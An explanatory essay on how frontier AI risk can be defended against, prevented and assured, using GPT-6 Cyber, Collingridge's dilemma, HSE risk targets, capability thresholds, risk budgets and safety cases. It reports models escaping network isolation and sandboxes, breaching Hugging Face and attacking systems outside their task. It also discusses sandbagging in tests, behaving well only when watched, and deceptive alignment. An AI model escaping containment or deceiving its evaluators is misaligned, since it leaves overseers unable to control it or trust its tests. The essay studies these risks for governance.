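# Defending against artificial intelligence and assuring that it will do no harm

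## Defence, prevention and assurance, and why timing matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, planning or programming. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose systems, called frontier models. These systems now carry out long tasks on computer networks with little supervision, and they can do damage there. This raises the questions of whether people can defend themselves against a harmful AI system, and what its developer can do and honestly promise before the system is finished and widely used.

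Discussions of this subject often confuse defence, prevention and assurance. A **defence** limits the harm an AI system can do once it exists, whoever built it. A **preventive measure** is a step taken before or during development, or before release, to keep a harmful system or harmful use from arising. **Assurance** is justified confidence that a system is safe enough, based on grounds open to inspection. Unlike the other two, assurance changes what people have good reason to believe rather than what can happen, so a system may be safe even though nobody is in a position to say so.

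### One model, four responses

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, illustrates the difference. It is a version of the company's general model, GPT-6 Astra, with extra training in computer security. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the model finds exploitable flaws in software, helps to fix them, and stays within the scope that a researcher sets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also used it to write working exploits (programs that turn a flaw into a break-in) for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. A criminal would want the same ability to find and exploit flaws.

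One response is to withhold the capability. OpenAI could have skipped the extra training, or trained the model to refuse, as GPT-6 Astra refuses some security requests. This is the most thorough form of prevention, but it also denies the tool to people who repair software, and it binds only the developer who chooses it. OpenAI instead restricted access, which is also a form of prevention. Only selected, approved customers can use the model, and OpenAI monitors for actions outside a customer's authorisation and has added protections against stolen credentials. How well this works depends on the quality of the vetting and monitoring.

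Patching the world's software is a defence. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has released fixes for many of the 81 flaws, and a repaired browser resists the same attack whether it comes from a rival's model or a human attacker. This work is never finished, because a newer model can find flaws that earlier ones missed. Mozilla had already used several generations of frontier models to harden Firefox before GPT-6 Cyber found flaws that all of them had missed.

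The remaining response is to show that the model is safe. OpenAI tested this by putting a vulnerable service within the model's reach but outside its permitted task. Help Net Security reports that the model left the service alone in 99.93% of tests, and in 100% when it also had the safety instructions that OpenAI adds in deployment. These results support only a narrow claim. A failure rate of 0.07% means seven break-ins in every 10,000 such tests, a perfect score over a limited number of trials does not show that the true failure rate is zero, and OpenAI was evaluating its own model. The test also doesn't cover approved customers who lie about which systems they may attack. Patching cannot supply the missing assurance, and it would still be needed even if the model scored better.

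### How a model gets its abilities, and how harm follows

A model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text or other data and produces an output. The output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers. In the first phase, a computer has the model predict the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the real continuation, and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this across an enormous body of writing.

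Reinforcement learning usually comes after that. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. To teach a model to find flaws, a developer might give a reward whenever an exploit works. The developer then has to test the model to find out what it has learned, because no engineer wrote the skill down line by line. Training will also reinforce a forbidden shortcut that raises the score, unless the scorer notices and penalises it.

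Harm can come from misuse, misalignment or accidents. **Misuse** is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when a thief uses a stolen account to have a model break into a hospital's network. **Misalignment** occurs when a system pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend. For example, a model told to examine one program might attack a neighbouring server because doing so helps it finish the task. An **accident** can happen without a malicious user or a misaligned model, as when an engineer types the wrong network address and the model follows the instruction and takes down a live system.

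A remedy for one of these causes does not carry over to the others. Vetting customers does not address misalignment, and a perfectly obedient model is, if anything, more useful to a thief. Developers tend to list risks by field, which cuts across these categories. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others. A real event can also have more than one of these causes. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), reported that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model, still in training, got round its network isolation and reached part of the internet. It used a configuration error that people had made in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses.

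### The stages at which a developer can act

A developer has several chances to prevent harm, and they differ mainly in how much it can still take back.

| Stage | What the developer can do | For a model that finds software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Choose which abilities to seek and which tasks to train on | Leave exploit-writing out of the training tasks |
| Training | Reward good conduct, isolate the model, test unfinished versions | Keep the model off the live internet |
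| Internal use | Limit what staff can connect to the model, and watch it | Keep it away from the company's own critical servers |
| Release | Choose customers, block dangerous requests, withdraw access | Serve only vetted security teams |
| Publication of weights | Decide whether to publish at all | Accept that anyone can copy the model and remove its refusals |

The last row concerns open-weight models, whose parameters, or weights, the developer publishes so that anyone can run and alter them. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can quickly close a user's account, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published.

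OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the sequence into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The main protections are isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use the model, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, and that OpenAI acknowledges the added risk. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model that reaches the High level of capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches the Critical level needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not mean to release it. GPT-6 Cyber is at the Critical level. Other developers' safety policies also provide for evaluation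 during training, before deployment and after it, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, gave the classic argument against waiting until the dangers are clear before acting. He argued that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary of the early phase: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

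His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the harm from leaded petrol. Today the damage is measurable, but changing course is hard. Collingridge called this growing resistance to change entrenchment. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, attributes it to interdependence, since other technologies develop around the established one and have to change with it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), find further causes in his work. Competitors race to perfect the same design and stop exploring others. Experts with a stake in a technology shield it from criticism. Technologies built in large units, with long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, are slow to correct. Frontier AI, with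 its huge data centres, has at least some of those features.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He thought people choose among new technologies under ignorance, which is worse than risk because they cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. His remedy was to keep decisions "corrigible". A decision is corrigible when people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was a mistake, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo it quickly at little expense. He regarded choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open as equivalent advice. The quantity to watch is the control cost, which is the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. Where nobody can estimate it beforehand, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because a mistake then wastes less.

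### What the critics dispute

Croy objects that corrigibility is expensive, as Collingridge admitted, so a developer must decide how much to spend on it, which requires some idea of how frequent and serious the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out such predictions. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have costed a programme to monitor it either. Croy adds that under complete ignorance there is no reason to prefer the corrigible path to any other. But he argues that ignorance is rarely complete. An engineer in 1990 could say far more about the effects of the electric car than anyone in 1908 could about the petrol car. He therefore settles for a weaker rule, that some of the options under development should always be corrigible. This seems right, and it makes Collingridge's remedy depend on the forecasting he hoped to do without.

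The historical record is evidence against at least the strong form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that industrial countries have controlled many technological risks rather well. Some new machines did harm in familiar ways, as with most emissions from combustion. In civil aviation and nuclear power, knowledge of rare disasters was poor, but a few competent organisations ran the systems and built in many layers of precaution. The article puts the eventual deaths from the Chernobyl reactor fire of 1986 at roughly 4,000, and those from coal-fired electricity in the United States at 13,200 in 2010 alone. It also concedes that a few decades without a very rare catastrophe cannot prove that the risk is under control.

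AI does not fit well with these successes. The article calls it a "weakly defined" technology, a single label for varied activities whose dangers depend on how people use them, which makes it harder to understand and control. But the difficulty depends on the particular harm. A break-in through a software flaw is a familiar kind of harm, even when a new kind of attacker commits it. Misalignment in a highly capable model is a new mechanism of harm, and the article finds that regulation is slowest and most contentious for new mechanisms.

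Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, question the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and complain that Collingridge never defines "early" or "late". They suspect that a strict demand for corrigibility would stop new technologies altogether. They also object that he treats control as something outsiders impose on a technology, when researchers can steer it from within. Genus and Stirling point out that he wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but did not explain who they are or how they would prevail against stronger interests. The obstacle to control may not be a lack of knowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of tobacco companies that learned from their own research that cigarettes caused cancer and went on selling them for decades.

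### Where AI fits the dilemma and where it departs from it

Much of the recent history of AI could illustrate Collingridge's book. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research finding that many risks of generative AI became clear only after wide deployment, and connects this with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) considers a popular automated stock-trading tool with a hidden vulnerability. A regulator who waits for full information may intervene too late, because by then the flaw has spread to more firms and markets than human inspectors can cover.

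Collingridge argued that knowledge of a technology's effects came largely from its use in society, which also entrenched it. With AI, developers can gain part of that knowledge between training and release, while they can still change their plans easily. Nobody could tell from a design document how well GPT-6 Cyber would attack a remote computer. OpenAI had to train and run the model, which succeeded in 48.5% of cases on a test called ExploitGym, against 32.1% for its predecessor. But OpenAI could learn this before any customer had the model. The car makers of 1908 had no comparable opportunity. Tests before release measure a model's ability, but how millions of people will use that ability and come to depend on it remains as hard to foresee as Collingridge said.

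The interval itself is also unsafe, because someone has to run a model to measure what it can do, and harm can begin there, inside the developer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which are models that act through software tools, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded from the incident that isolated computing environments could not by themselves contain highly capable models. In a controlled exercise, agents using GPT-6 Cyber together with other OpenAI models also escaped from isolated virtual environments and ran code on the host computers. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a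 "loss of control". That number is an allegation in a lawsuit, but the breach alone shows that a rule which applies only at release can come too late.

Collingridge's remedy therefore has to apply during development, and some of it is now visible there. After the escape of 20 September, IT之家 reports, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from a research model within 35 seconds of an order. Stopping a model this way has a low control cost in Collingridge's terms, provided somebody notices the mistake in time to give the order. The 11-day halt also goes a little way towards answering Croy's objection, because it gives a figure for one part of the cost of correction.

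Assurance has to move earlier for the same reason. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. A developer that accepts this timing has to justify the next stretch of training before it can test the resulting model, so its evidence must come from earlier versions, the training method, and the strength of the containment around the run.

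## Setting the harm and the level of risk to be ruled out

No evidence could establish a developer's promise that "our AI will not cause harm". The promise has no end date, covers every use by every person, and does not distinguish an insult from an epidemic. It also requires the probability of harm to be zero. In 1988, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed the country's nuclear stations, rejected a zero-risk standard even for reactors. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* starts from the observation that there is no such thing as "nil risk", and that a remote event may still happen.

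### Turning the promise into a claim

HSE breaks any risk into an event, its probability, and the severity of its consequences. With AI, the event needs a fuller description because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A safety claim has to specify harm to whom counts, how severe it must be, over what period, and which version of the system is covered and who is using it. For GPT-6 Cyber, a claim specific enough to judge might be that the model, as OpenAI serves it to approved customers under its present monitoring, has less than a stated probability of causing an incident in the next twelve months that kills more than 50 people anywhere.

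Small changes to that wording can change the verdict. "Anywhere" extends the claim to hospital patients who have never heard of the model. "As OpenAI serves it" excludes stolen copies, which need a separate claim. The verdict also depends on who the customers are. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI first gave the model to selected members of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised security work, and planned to extend it to all approved members within weeks. A claim about the selected members gives little assurance about the full membership.

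The **tolerable risk** is the probability of a stated harm that a decision-maker will allow. It should be fixed before anyone judges the evidence, because a developer who sees the results first can always pick a limit that those results meet. HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it roughly as it is.

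### Finding the hazards of one model

A **hazard** is a condition of a system or its use that could lead to harm, and analysts have to identify hazards before estimating any probabilities. For GPT-6 Cyber, they would begin with the most the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time measurement of ability as a lower bound, since better tools and prompting may draw out more later. CNA reports that the model helped write exploits for 948 Linux flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, so the list of hazards has to include new attacks as well as faster versions of old ones.

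The analyst then lists every actor that could turn those abilities into harm, including the model itself. For each actor, the analyst traces a path from the first step to the injured party and notes what would have to fail along the way. The table gives four example paths.

| Hazard | A path to harm | What would have to fail |
|---|---|---|
| An approved customer lies about its targets | The model writes an exploit for a hospital's servers and the customer uses it for extortion | Vetting and monitoring |
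| A thief takes over a customer's account | The same ability reaches someone OpenAI never vetted | Protection of credentials |
| The model leaves its permitted task | It breaks into a neighbouring system and stops it | Training, instructions and isolation |
| Someone copies the model or its findings | A thief obtains exploits for flaws that nobody has repaired | Security of the model and speed of patching |

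The last hazard, which is easy to overlook, is the theft of what defensive work produces. OpenAI has sent the maintainers of Linux 304 critical findings with proposed patches, but a collection of working exploits is worth stealing until the maintainers act. CNA also reports that OpenAI sees groups trying to distil its models, which means training a copy on a model's answers.

The last comparison is with what the same attacker could do without the model. If a criminal could have bought an equally good exploit cheaply, the model has added little to the danger.

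Nobody can prove that a list of hazards is complete, and a wrong estimate of a model's abilities makes everything based on it unreliable. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The list therefore has to stay open to revision, and an unexpected test result should be enough to prompt a review.

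### Targets in older industries

British safety law requires operators to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies this by sorting risks into three regions. It rules out risks in the unacceptable region whatever the benefits, barring exceptional circumstances. In the broadly acceptable region, it usually demands nothing further unless a reasonable precaution is available. Between them is the tolerable region. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, a risk in this region is tolerable only when it is ALARP, so getting a risk just below the upper limit is not enough. HSE can also weight the comparison of costs and benefits towards safety, so that an operator may refuse a precaution only when its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent.

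HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the upper limit on the yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". Actual rates are usually far lower. In 1999/2000 the risk was 1 in 21,438 for construction workers and 1 in 388,565 for service workers. The public's yearly risk of death from gas averaged 1 in 1,510,000. For comparison, HSE's nuclear document puts the risk from five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend at 1 in 100 and the risk from lightning at 1 in 10 million.

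This framework began with nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that HSE publish tolerable levels of risk for workers and the public. HSE did so, and then applied the approach to other major industrial risks, while warning that the same limits might not suit every industry. Civil aviation measures risk per flight hour rather than per year, and the customary target for a system failure that would destroy an airliner is about one in a billion. No manufacturer could fly a new aircraft long enough to observe such a low rate, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often those failures would coincide.

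HSE's limits apply to the risk each individual faces, so they are a poor fit for a rare event that kills many people at once. Suppose an AI-enabled attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 50 people in a country of 70 million. It adds about 1 in 14 billion to the average resident's yearly risk of death, far less than lightning does. An event with the same probability that killed everyone would put each person at HSE's upper limit for the public. For such events, HSE holds that some consequences are too extreme to accept however unlikely they are, and that under uncertainty a regulator may need to give more weight to the consequences than to their likelihood.

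### Capability thresholds in place of probabilities

AI developers mostly do not work to a stated probability of disaster. They use **capability thresholds**, levels of ability that, once a model reaches them, oblige the developer to add safeguards or stop. The relation between the two is easiest to see if the probability of a catastrophe is written as a chain:

probability of harm = (the model is able) × (someone, or the model, tries) × (the safeguards fail) × (outside defences fail)

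Each factor assumes the ones before it. A developer can test the first factor directly, and if the model plainly cannot do the dangerous thing, the product is close to zero and nobody has to estimate the other factors. Those are much harder to estimate because there is no long record of AI catastrophes to count, attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them, and each new model differs from the one whose record people know. A neural network also has no component comparable to a pump with a measured failure rate.

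OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three categories. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and a Critical capability creates a new route to such harm.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human intervention |
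| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth a very capable mid-career research engineer to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for instance by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

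OpenAI's decisions on Astra show how a developer can apply a risk threshold without estimating a probability. In August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the model did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical, but it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model met the threshold. Under this approach, a developer takes precautions unless it can rule out the risk, which is sensible where an error could do serious harm.

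Once a model has crossed a threshold, the first factor no longer supports the argument, which has to rely on the rest of the chain. At this point OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which implies an acceptable probability without stating it. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for every category of risk there except harmful manipulation. It compares the remaining risk with "acceptable levels", but the framework gives no figure for them.

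OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from 2023, according to Constantin, though it still used the Critical level to rate GPT-6 Cyber in November. It has since proposed a different measure for thresholds that all developers would share. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes an essay of 30 November in which OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

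A shared measure could stop each company from choosing the test that suits it. But according to InfoCom, a Greek technology site citing TechCrunch, Pachocki concedes that laboratories' perplexity values are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's values, which come from its internal code. Perplexity is also a less direct measure of harm than the existing thresholds. It may show that a model is generally more able, but not whether the model can break into a power station.

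### Which harms count

A threshold makes sense only in relation to a harm, and OpenAI sets that harm very high. In the *Preparedness Framework*, "severe harm" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
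- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for harm.
- **Severe:** the path leads to harm on the scale just described.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) sets a lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a kind the law lists. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with that law, and uses 50 deaths or $1 billion in that document. The company therefore works with two definitions, and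 a cyberattack that killed 500 people would meet only the one with the lower threshold.

Anthropic has proposed similar numbers for federal law. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* cites a Politico report of 16 October 2026 on a draft bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Anthropic confirmed to Reuters that the bill represents proposals it published earlier in the year.

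TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) objects that 49 deaths and $999 million in damage would apparently not matter. Any numerical threshold invites that objection. A more serious problem is that the definitions leave out some kinds of harm. A fraud that used AI to take $1,000 from each of two million people would cost $2 billion, but it might not count as a single incident. Chemical attacks are not among the three causes in Anthropic's draft as reported. Gradual harms, such as discrimination or a slow loss of trust in elections, tend to fail OpenAI's fifth criterion.

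Persuasion is the most disputed omission. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it from the tracked risks, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would rely instead on its terms of service, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring after release. The LessWrong essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* replies that an extremely persuasive model could convince people of almost anything, including that it isn't persuasive. If so, persuasion would undermine the judgement that every other threshold depends on, whether or not each individual harm could be reversed. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but calls its approach exploratory and sets no tiers for it.

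The argument for a narrow scope is that it makes a rule enforceable. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to persuade a federal judge to stop a model, and a judge can decide whether a cyberattack threatens 50 lives far more easily than whether a chatbot is bad for democracy. It should also be hard to halt a product over trivial matters. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than a competing bill in the House of Representatives.

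This defence justifies the definition as a test for halting a model, but not for deciding what a developer should investigate. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* points out that none of the recent incidents, which include test models escaping isolation, caused mass casualties or damage in the billions. They were still the best available warning of how something worse might happen. The draft's requirement that harm be "imminent" may be more limiting than its figure of 50, because evidence that a model can escape its controls seldom shows when a disaster would happen.

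### A risk budget

A threshold applies to one model at a time, while the public bears the risk from all of them together. A risk budget starts from the total. Suppose a society will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that frontier AI causes an incident with more than 50 deaths. Suppose also that there are 10 developers with 5 models each, and that each model has 4 hazards, as in the table for GPT-6 Cyber. That makes 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 shares, and an equal division gives

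0.0001 ÷ 200 = 0.0000005,

or 5 in 10 million per year for each hazard of each model. The sum is safe even if the hazards are connected, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the total of their separate probabilities. But if the same mistaken assumption lies behind all 200 estimates, they will all be wrong together.

A risk budget that seems relaxed in total can still be demanding. At the 0.07% failure rate from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Cyber without the deployment instructions, a million comparable tasks a year would produce about 700 intrusions. To stay within a budget of 5 in 10 million, the chance of a given intrusion leading to more than 50 deaths would have to be below about 1 in 1.4 billion. Most intrusions kill nobody, real tasks seldom put a vulnerable target within such easy reach, and the model had no failures with the instructions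 added. But nobody has measured the chance that an intrusion would kill more than 50 people, and demonstrating a risk of 5 in 10 million by trials alone would take millions of trials.

Equal shares are only a starting point. A regulator might give more of the budget to models with large benefits, or less to open-weight models, which nobody can recall. If the number of developers doubles and the total budget stays fixed, every share halves, so a model that was within its limit last year may exceed it this year without changing.

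### Should anyone set a number that nobody can measure?

The case against numerical targets is strong. An estimate of 5 in 10 million for a new kind of system rests largely on judgement, and a developer with a product to sell will be tempted to adjust its assumptions until the estimate meets the target. A precise figure can also make guesswork look more reliable than it is. Numerical targets cause trouble even in industries with decades of failure data, and the process-safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticise them in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. A regulator can also refuse a risk without numbers. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* notes that the British classes of unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable apply whether or not anyone can quantify the risk.

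A developer that releases a system without stating a risk target still accepts some level of risk, and only the developer knows roughly what it is. Two executives can agree that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk while one has 1 in 100 in mind and the other 1 in a million. Stating a target exposes that disagreement before release and lets people add up risks across companies, which capability thresholds cannot do. It also lets the people who bear the risk take part in the choice. HSE met resistance to this in the 1980s, when many experts thought risk estimates were too uncertain and too difficult for the public. It published its figures anyway because it believed the people exposed should make the final judgement, with the best technical advice available.

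It is better to set the target for total harm and to be modest about the estimates. A target of 1 in 10,000 a year expresses how much risk a society will accept, so setting it requires no knowledge of AI. The estimate for each model should be a range, with reasons given. If the range includes values on both sides of the limit, the developer should treat the limit as exceeded, as OpenAI did with Astra's capability threshold. Capability thresholds are still useful as triggers, because a developer can test for them early. OpenAI says it already estimates probabilities for three of its four risk categories, so it could publish those estimates now, along with the level of risk it is prepared to accept.

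## Arguing that a system is safe: the safety case

Engineers in several older industries use a **safety case** to argue that a particular system meets its risk target. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in the setting where people will use it. The developer usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to release a product. A reviewer looks for weaknesses, and the case then goes to the decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

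### Origins in nuclear power

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). At the time, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly meant following design rules. A series of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led engineers to question this approach, because a company that had followed every rule had little reason to ask what else could go wrong. A safety case makes the company, which knows its own plant best, responsible for asking that question and leaves it free to choose its methods. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases for Britain's offshore installations. Defence, aerospace, healthcare and self-driving cars have also adopted them.

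Buhl and colleagues think the same freedom would suit AI. Models change so fast that detailed rules written for today's models would soon be out of date, whereas a developer can write a new argument for each model. They admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and such evidence is hard to collect when accidents are rare. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but critics say an adequate one is so hard to write and review that safety cases often give false assurance.

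### The parts of a case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives are what must be true for the system to be safe enough, such as a risk below a fixed limit. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives. The evidence, such as test results, supports the individual steps of the arguments. The scope is the set of conditions under which the safety case holds.

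Buhl and colleagues give the example of a model with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free account can use, while an AI assistant flags suspicious activity to staff. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10 million per year. The developer argues that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, and breaks this claim down into "red lines", dangerous abilities that the model must not have. The evidence includes a consultation with experts on where to draw the red lines, test results, a report from outside red-teamers (people who try to make the system fail), and a forecast of how far the model's abilities will grow after release. The case allows for a year of better prompting and tools and a certain amount of extra training. Once the model exceeds these allowances, the developer has to write a new case.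 Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be good enough, even for the models of the near future.

A policy such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers all of a company's models, while a safety case covers a single model. To make a safety case, the developer must show that the model complies with the policy and also justify the policy itself, by explaining why the thresholds are set where they are and why a model just below them is safe enough to release.

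### A small case for one hazard

In the example of GPT-6 Cyber, the hazard is that the model leaves its permitted task and breaks into a neighbouring system. The risk budget limits the probability of an incident with more than 50 deaths to 5 in 10 million per year. Suppose customers give the model a million tasks a year in which it can reach a vulnerable outside system. A developer could divide the main claim into sub-claims about the model's conduct, the monitoring and the damage. The figures here are hypothetical.

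| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **Conduct:** the model attempts a break-in in at most 1 in 10,000 of these tasks | Tests with a vulnerable service placed outside the permitted task | The model behaves with customers as it does in tests |
| **Monitoring:** staff and software stop at least 99 in 100 attempts | Exercises in which testers stage break-ins | Real attempts are no harder to notice than staged ones |
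| **Damage:** an intrusion that gets through has less than a 5 in 10 million chance of killing more than 50 people | Records of past attacks on hospitals, power and water | A model's intrusions do no more damage than human ones |

A million tasks would then produce at most 100 attempts, and at most one would get past the monitoring. That intrusion would have less than a 5 in 10 million chance of killing more than 50 people, so the main claim holds, but with no margin.

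Test results establish the sub-claim about conduct only if the developer also explains why a service that testers set up is as tempting as a real company's server, and why the model could not tell the two apart. Feakins and colleagues found this kind of reasoning missing from one published AI framework, which placed evidence directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack.

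The damage figure has the weakest support, since nobody has measured it. But the assumption most likely to fail is that the model behaves with customers as it does in tests, because customers will put it in situations that no tester thought of. If customers' own instructions weakened OpenAI's deployment instructions, and the rate of attempts rose to the 0.07% seen in tests without the deployment instructions, there would be 700 attempts and 7 intrusions a year, and the risk would be seven times the limit. A developer who wrote the argument out this way would know to watch the rate of attempts among its first customers before admitting more.

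### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer can make for a system's safety into four kinds: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

A developer making an inability argument claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried or someone asked it to. A single demonstration of the dangerous ability refutes the claim, and it may come months after release, when a user finds better prompts or connects the model to better tools. The argument also fails if the model deliberately underperformed in tests. This is the easiest argument to make for a weak model, but developers can no longer make it once a model is capable enough. OpenAI already cannot make it about cyberattacks for GPT-6 Cyber.

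In a control argument, the developer grants that the system may be able to cause a catastrophe and argues that measures around it, such as isolation and monitoring, would prevent one even if the system tried to cause it. The argument fails if there is a way past those measures that the developer did not consider. It also weakens as the system becomes more capable and can find more ways past them, but it should hold for longer than an inability argument because the developer can strengthen the measures over the same period.

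A trustworthiness argument is that a system will behave as its developers intend even though it could do otherwise. Evidence that the system behaves well only when watched would defeat the argument. A more capable system is not necessarily less trustworthy, but its trustworthiness is harder to show because it is better at recognising a test and behaving well during it. In the worst case, which researchers call deceptive alignment, a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

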